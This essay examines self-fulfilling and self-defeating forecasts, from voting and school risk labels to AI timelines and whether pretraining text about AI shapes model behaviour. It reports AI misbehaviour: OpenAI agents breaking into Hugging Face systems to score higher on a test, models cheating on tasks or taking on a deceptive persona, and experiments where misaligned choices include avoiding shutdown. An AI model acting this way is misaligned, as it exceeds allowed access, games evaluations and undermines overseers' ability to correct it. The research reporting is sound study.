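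Oleg Urminsky raised a better objection, based on similar experiments he had run with Lucy Shen. Across four of their studies, with 854 participants, the type of forecast had no significant effect on whether people said they would vote. One of the *Projecting Confidence* team replied that people can say they will vote without doing it, and that 93% of people in the team's own survey had said they would, which left little room for an effect. Gelman thought the null result was too noisy to settle the question and remained undecided. The game is the better test of behaviour, but its players had no campaign or neighbours urging them to vote, and no sense of civic duty to do so.

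Evidence from real elections is mixed. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls came out. A forecast would probably have a smaller effect, because it leaves much more doubt about the winner. *One in a Million* (Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017) reports a field experiment on how close people thought the 2010 US governor elections would be. According to Westwood and colleagues, postcards telling people how close a race was had no effect on turnout, but nobody could check whether recipients had read them. Telephone calls reporting a closer race did raise turnout among the people reached.

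A mistaken forecast can serve as a natural experiment, because its apparent influence can't be explained by its accuracy. On election night in 2018, FiveThirtyEight's model briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives, an error caused by the way it handled partial vote counts. The odds of a Republican win on the betting site PredictIt rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Some traders may have misread the same partial counts themselves, but the timing suggests that the forecast moved the markets. It had no such effect on the House election, which the Republicans lost.

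### Warnings that lead to prevention

Pandemic forecasts are a familiar example of self-defeating predictions. In March 2020 epidemiologists at Imperial College London estimated that Covid-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain if nobody tried to slow its spread. A week later the government ordered people to stay at home, and the first wave killed far fewer.

The estimate was a conditional forecast of deaths without any response, so the lower death toll did not falsify it. It is also hard to say how much of the response the estimate caused, because ministers could see hospitals in Italy filling up and British cases rising, and many people would have stayed at home without an order. An unconditional forecast of 510,000 deaths would have been more clearly self-defeating, but also a worse forecast, because its makers could easily have foreseen that people would react.

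### School dropout predictions in Wisconsin

A school's early warning system is meant to prevent the failures it predicts. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran one that estimated each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time and labelled the student low, moderate or high risk. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) checked these predictions against the later records of about 215,000 students. Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of high-risk students.

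The system therefore ranked students well, but these rates don't show whether its labels helped anybody. To find out, Perdomo and colleagues compared students just above and just below the cut-off for the high-risk label. A student counted as high risk if her estimated chance of graduating, plus a margin of about three points, was below 78.5%. Students on either side of the cut-off were nearly identical apart from the label, so a sudden difference in their graduation rates would be an effect of the label.

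Among 1,888 students near the cut-off, the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points compared with the moderate-risk label (95% confidence interval: −2 to 11.6). An effect of five points would be valuable, since it is roughly the gap in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles. But the data are also compatible with no effect, and the estimate applies only to students near the cut-off.

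The scores were also consistently too pessimistic, probably because the model was bad at estimating absolute risk, even though it ranked students well. White students with a score of around 35% graduated about 80% of the time, a gap of 45 points. Scores would also look too pessimistic if schools had helped many at-risk students graduate, but the label's estimated effect was about five points, much too small to be the main explanation.

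The effect may have been weak because schools did not act on the labels. The state recommended that schools attend to high-risk students first. But it did not tell them how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what the schools did, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). Perdomo and colleagues therefore could not tell whether schools had ignored the labels or had offered help that didn't work.

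They also argue that individual predictions added little, because information about schools and districts alone would have directed help about as well. Dropout was so concentrated that five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Much of the predictions' accuracy thus came from circumstances that labeling one student could not change.

A randomised trial of early warning systems in 73 schools in the American Midwest was not restricted to students near a cut-off. After a year, chronic absence was slightly lower in the schools with a system. Perdomo and colleagues report no effect on the other outcomes, but *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the systems also reduced course failure. A year was too short to measure the effect on graduation.

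### Bank runs and a fraud

Researchers can't ethically start a rumour about a real bank to see whether it fails, so economic historians look for signs of trouble that existed before a run. If a bank's earlier finances and outside economic shocks explain its failure, the depositors who withdrew their money were probably right to think it was in trouble; otherwise, a self-fulfilling panic becomes plausible.

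The studies that Biggs reviews give only limited support to Merton's example of the bank run. Runs did hit sound banks. In the American panic of 1893, banks that suspended withdrawals and later reopened had looked no different beforehand from banks that escaped trouble. In the 1920s, deposit insurance in some states roughly halved the number of suspensions caused by runs, but runs caused only a small share of all suspensions.

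Runs seldom destroyed solvent banks, however. The banks that failed in the 1930s were already financially weaker than those that survived, even in the Chicago panic of 1932, in which Merton set his story. Solvent banks could survive a run because large depositors, who knew more about a bank's finances, kept their confidence in it.

This evidence is good for detecting runs on healthy banks but less useful for separating the causes of failure in weak ones. A weak bank's failure can look predictable from its accounts even if the bank might have recovered had its depositors stayed. Widespread fear may also have lowered the value of banks' assets, which would make their poor finances partly a result of the panic.

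Investors in Charles Ponzi's 1920 scheme could not have foreseen real profits, because there were none. He promised people in Boston a 50% return in 45 days from trading in international postal coupons, but he never made the trades and paid early investors with later investors' money. Each payment seemed to confirm his promise and brought in more people, so the belief in high returns produced those returns for a while. The sums invested quadrupled every month, and about 20,000 people invested in July alone. Most investors kept their money in even after Ponzi, who was under investigation, stopped taking deposits. The scheme collapsed some weeks later, when a newspaper discovered that he had once been arrested for fraud.

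### Why strong effects can be rare

False beliefs had clear effects in the experiments, but the evidence from 1930s banks suggests that they seldom did the damage Merton imagined. These findings are compatible because experimenters supply the false beliefs, whereas outside the laboratory people have to form and keep them.

In school records from Michigan, teachers' expectations had an estimated effect of 1.35 standard deviations among African American pupils. Moving from the lowest to the highest expectation would raise a predicted grade from C to B+. Yet the teachers' expectations mostly matched pupils' earlier results and were not biased against African American or lower-class pupils. Expectations could therefore have a powerful effect on a pupil without causing much of the difference between groups. Biggs cautions that Michigan classrooms in the 1950s might have given a different result.

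A prediction's influence also depends on what people can do about it. A depositor can withdraw her money in minutes, but a school counsellor who reads a risk score may have no tutor to offer. So the size of an effect in one setting is a poor guide to its size in another. Even within a single setting, the estimates cover only part of the response function. The voting game gives an average slope, and the Wisconsin study gives the size of one jump at one cut-off. A forecaster would need to know much more of the function to find a fixed point.

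## Whether AI forecasts shape AI development

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Some of its readers run AI companies, invest in them or regulate them, so they can bring the date forward or push it back. This could happen in at least four ways:

- A company or government reads that very powerful AI is close, fears that a rival will build it first, and hurries. The AI then arrives sooner.
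- Investors read the same forecast and expect large profits. Their money pays for more chips and researchers, and progress speeds up.
- Someone reads a warning about dangerous AI and notices the power more than the danger, or decides that he could build it more safely than others. He starts a company, and the warning has advertised what it warned against.
- Officials or companies take a warning seriously and slow down or add safeguards. The harm comes later or never comes.

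Working faster, investing and starting new companies all help a short AI timeline come true. Preventing a predicted harm makes the forecast of that harm wrong, and also makes the timeline wrong if it slows progress enough. One forecast could have all these effects at once, and they might partly cancel out.

Researchers can't randomly assign forecasts to AI companies, as experimenters did with players in the voting game. So the best evidence is usually a document in which someone with power over AI gives a forecast as a reason for a decision, though people don't always give their real reasons. It is much weaker evidence if a decision simply came after a forecast. If there is a plausible mechanism but no such decision, the forecast's influence is only a conjecture.

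### AI 2027 and its readers

Much of the recent argument concerns *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story about a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research and soon surpass people. The story has one ending in which the company races on and everyone dies, and another in which it slows down and humanity flourishes.

The team wrote that the story was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal was accuracy. In a footnote they added that some people mix prediction with recommendation to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, which they "emphatically" were not doing. But a forecast can influence people in ways its makers did not intend. For example, readers could take 2027 as a firm date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. It was only the team's single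 most likely year, and their median dates were somewhat later. In November 2025 they added a note to prevent misunderstanding.

The story reached people who could act on it. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the story, reports in *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* that almost a million people visited the website within weeks and that team members gave a talk at OpenAI. The *New York Times* columnist Douthat (2025) questioned the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, about the story in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Later that month the US vice-president, JD Vance, told Douthat that he had read Kokotajlo's paper and was worried. Asked about a pause, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He gave the forecast as a reason for concern but not for any decision. His fear of China can't have come from the story alone, since American officials had treated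 China as a rival for years.

Saffron Huang, who works on AI's effects on society, objected that trying to predict AI accurately was "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she argues that the team's credentials and smooth narrative make one future look inevitable. Readers who might have prevented the predicted harm may then give up, which would make the warning self-fulfilling. Her evidence is that one friend in AI safety found the story depressing, so this remains a conjecture.

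According to Huang, Kokotajlo replied that he didn't want a self-fulfilling prophecy and didn't expect to have that much influence. He also preferred a broad public debate to a few powerful people influencing events in private, and planned to publish recommendations later. These replies are in tension, because a forecast with too little influence to speed up AI probably has too little to start a useful debate. Huang thinks Kokotajlo underrates his influence and should have published the recommendations with the story. The group has since published some, and the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes one of them, a plan for an international effort to slow AI.

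A better defence of publishing forecasts is that withholding them also has effects. By April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. If independent forecasters had kept quiet, officials and investors would still have heard the companies' forecasts but would have heard fewer warnings. Popper's historicist similarly said that a social scientist could cause an event by failing to predict it.

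### Racing, investing and building

The worry about racing is older than *AI 2027*. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race was dangerous even if no race was under way, because it could start one and could make rivals less willing to cooperate or take time over safety.

Politicians now use such talk to justify policy. In an interview reported by The Blaze, Vance said that if the US let China catch up in AI, it might never regain its lead. He also described plans to train more scientists and cut energy regulation. He came close to giving a prediction as a reason to hurry, but the prediction was his own, and it was about who would lead, not when AI would reach a particular level.

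Semafor reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in a January 2026 essay that world-transforming AI could be two years away, and that democracies must move fast to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. The measures he discussed included limits on chip exports to China and research into safe AI. Export limits slow a rival down, so a forecast that powerful AI will arrive soon doesn't always lead to a faster race.

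The evidence on investment mostly concerns general expectations, not particular forecasts. In the AI Futures Project's post on reactions to its story, the writer Anton Leicht argues that technology companies are betting on AI predictions when they invest. The group replies that investors need little persuading, since the start-up Safe Superintelligence was valued at $30 billion without ever having made a product. That valuation must rest on beliefs about the future, but the investors may have formed them without reading anyone's timeline. Huang adds that hype can attract so much money to a technology that the technology wins because of the money. Hype could clearly make a prediction come true this way, but she doesn't trace any investment to a forecast.

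Founders have said more plainly that warnings led them to build AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he founded Anthropic partly because he thought the risks depended on who built AI and how. He hoped that a careful company would push its rivals to be careful too, but he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this strategy also pushes rivals to race towards superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long warned that AI could kill everyone. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, credited him with helping DeepMind get funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was probably teasing Yudkowsky, but both founders cited general warnings about AI risk, rather than dated forecasts, as a reason for starting a company.

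### Warnings as reasons to slow down

In July 2026 staff at AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, said he signed because of a forecast. He compared the coming "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and said people must coordinate to slow it down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that an event rather than a forecast moved Altman. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said this forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

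In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave both kinds of reason to slow down. He pointed to the Hugging Face attack and the growing use of AI to build AI, and he forecast that in 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents might take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is the clearest case of a decision-maker giving a forecast as a reason to slow down. But he also wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Early warnings had evidently not been enough to persuade him, and he changed his mind after seeing what newer models did.

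### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its timelines. It was responding to an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. The term means AI so good that a company would rather use it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

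The 2027 forecast is conditional on "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so Lifland and colleagues can both predict and warn. In the same post, they call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. A pause would not falsify the forecast, just as the lockdown did not falsify Imperial College's estimate.

But the condition covers only slowing down. Suppose the AI would have arrived in 2028, but a rival company reads the forecast and hurries, so the AI arrives in 2027. Nobody has slowed down, so the condition holds, and the forecast comes true partly because it was published. To exclude this, the forecasters would also have to say how fast they assumed companies would work and how much they assumed investors would spend. The word "substantial" is also vague, so if the forecast failed, people could argue about whether some small delay had broken the condition. And if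 there were a long pause, nobody could observe what would have happened without it.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

At the end of November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the paragraph in which he gave his reasons. Anthropic had decided to require higher standards of security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) and needed time to meet them. No incident had prompted the decision.

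That paragraph contains no forecast. Amodei had set out the harms he expected in September, so forecasts are a stated reason for his general policy of slowing down. They are at most an implied reason for this delay, since taking a precaution implies some expectation of harm. The AI Futures Project's update came out shortly before the announcement, but the timing alone doesn't show that it influenced the decision. Amodei says only that Anthropic made the decision "recently", so the company may have decided before the update appeared. One commenter also wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway.

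Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic loses little of that time. Amodei also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for AI research. In Lifland's model, a superhuman AI researcher would arrive about two weeks later if Anthropic kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, but they ran the same group's model, so their result is not independent confirmation.

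So even if a forecast did cause the six-week delay, it would barely have defeated itself. A shift of two or three days is far too small to detect in a forecast that is uncertain by many months. With so small an effect, the delay could hardly count as the "substantial" slowdown that would excuse the November forecast if it failed.

The estimate of two to three days has weaknesses. Less than three months before the November update, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's figures implied. The estimate also concerns when capabilities arrive, whereas Anthropic wanted the time for security and alignment work. If that work succeeds, it could prevent the attack Amodei predicted in September even if equally capable agents arrive on schedule.

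### What a track record can't settle

If forecasts sped up AI, we might expect to see it in their track record. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that most had been too slow. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they reached $100 billion by July. Progress ran at 70% to 90% of the pace in the story *AI 2027*, making it one of the most accurate forecasts.

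These errors fit two different explanations. Suppose a forecaster expects a milestone in 36 months and it arrives in 24. She may have misjudged the trend, or she may have judged it correctly and other people's exciting forecasts attracted money that sped up the work by a year. The recorded error is 12 months in both cases.

Todd explains his errors without the Oedipus effect. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether AI would keep up the faster progress it had made since 2024, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. That explains why his numbers were too low, but not why the faster trend continued, and forecasts may have contributed to that. Most people predicted slow progress and were wrong, which is evidence against the idea that forecasts are generally strongly self-fulfilling. But a few bold forecasts could still have influenced investors more than hundreds of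 cautious ones. The heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, and their accuracy could have come from their influence over how fast their companies move as well as from foresight.

Showing that timelines shortened as progress accelerated would not help establish that forecasts shape AI development, either. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They had changed their forecasts mainly because recent models had improved faster than they expected. Shorter timelines would therefore accompany faster progress even if nobody at an AI company read the forecasts.

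### Training models on predictions about AI

Predictions could also change AI without persuading anybody. Language models learn from internet text, which includes many stories and forecasts in which AI deceives people or seizes power. A model trained on this text may reproduce the behaviour when a prompt casts it as an AI assistant. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*. Popper did not consider this possibility, but his definition covers it, because the text is information that helps shape the systems it describes.

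As with other predictions, it is hard to tell whether writing about AI misbehaviour foresaw it or influenced it. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, finds it suspicious that much of the misbehaviour seen in AI closely matches what people had already described online. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he offers three explanations: the writers may have been right, researchers may look only for behaviour they expect, or the writings may have caused the behaviour. He calls the problem "pretty hypothetical" because there has been so little research.

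Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested it by training four versions of a model from scratch on different text. They then gave each version 4,174 short scenarios with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. The misaligned action always offered some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown. For 2,671 of the scenarios, they had also generated thousands of documents about AI in similar situations. They added documents in which the AI behaved well to one training set and documents in which it behaved badly to another, in each case as about 1% of the text. They generated no documents for the remaining scenarios, which test whether the effect spreads. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action.

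| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly changed the models' choices, but the extra documents about misaligned AI had a modest effect, and only on the scenarios they matched. Removing most discussion of AI had a larger effect. However, the filter removed about 9% of the pretraining data, including general discussion of AI and fiction about evil machines, so this result doesn't isolate the influence of forecasts. *AI 2027* inspired one of the experiment's scenarios, about an AI designing its successor, but nobody measured the effect of the story itself.

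Tice and colleagues then gave all four versions the same further training as assistants. Afterwards, the version with extra documents about misaligned AI chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary version. One possible reason is that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier to train away later. But when the team added such documents only near the end of pretraining, they found lasting increases in misaligned choices. The benefit of documents about aligned AI also lasted. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version with those documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary version.

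The experiment used models far smaller than the leading ones, trained each version only once, and left out much of the later training that leading companies now use. It also tested the models by having them choose between two written options, which is much simpler than carrying out a long task. The results therefore show that the mechanism exists, but not how strongly it affects the AI systems people use.

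In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, published before this study, the AI Futures Project defended writing scenarios like its own. The group argued that later training matters much more than pretraining and that one more story is "a drop in the ocean". It cited an Anthropic experiment in which false documents about Claude cheating on tasks made a Claude model cheat more, until ordinary further training mostly removed the effect. The reversal that Tice and colleagues found supports this defence, but the lasting effect of their documents about aligned AI suggests that pretraining matters more than the group claimed.

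A small amount of text can also matter if it closely concerns the model being trained. Transformer reports that Claude 4 sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI during training, probably because its data included published transcripts from Anthropic's own research on deception. Anthropic had to take extra steps to remove the behaviour. The AI Futures Project concedes that if its scenario proved very accurate, a future AI might identify with the one in the story.

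AI companies could filter predictions of misbehaviour out of their training data, but Tice and colleagues got much better results by adding examples of good behaviour. Adding these examples worked about as well whether or not the other text had been filtered. Many of them describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, and a model that has seen no discussion of such choices may be poorly prepared to make them. Filtering also misses some documents, whereas a model trained on text labelled good or bad might learn to recognise bad examples nobody had labelled.

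The case for filtering out descriptions of how people monitor AI is stronger, because a model could learn from them how to avoid detection. Companies can remove these descriptions when they assemble training data, without asking anyone to stop publishing forecasts.
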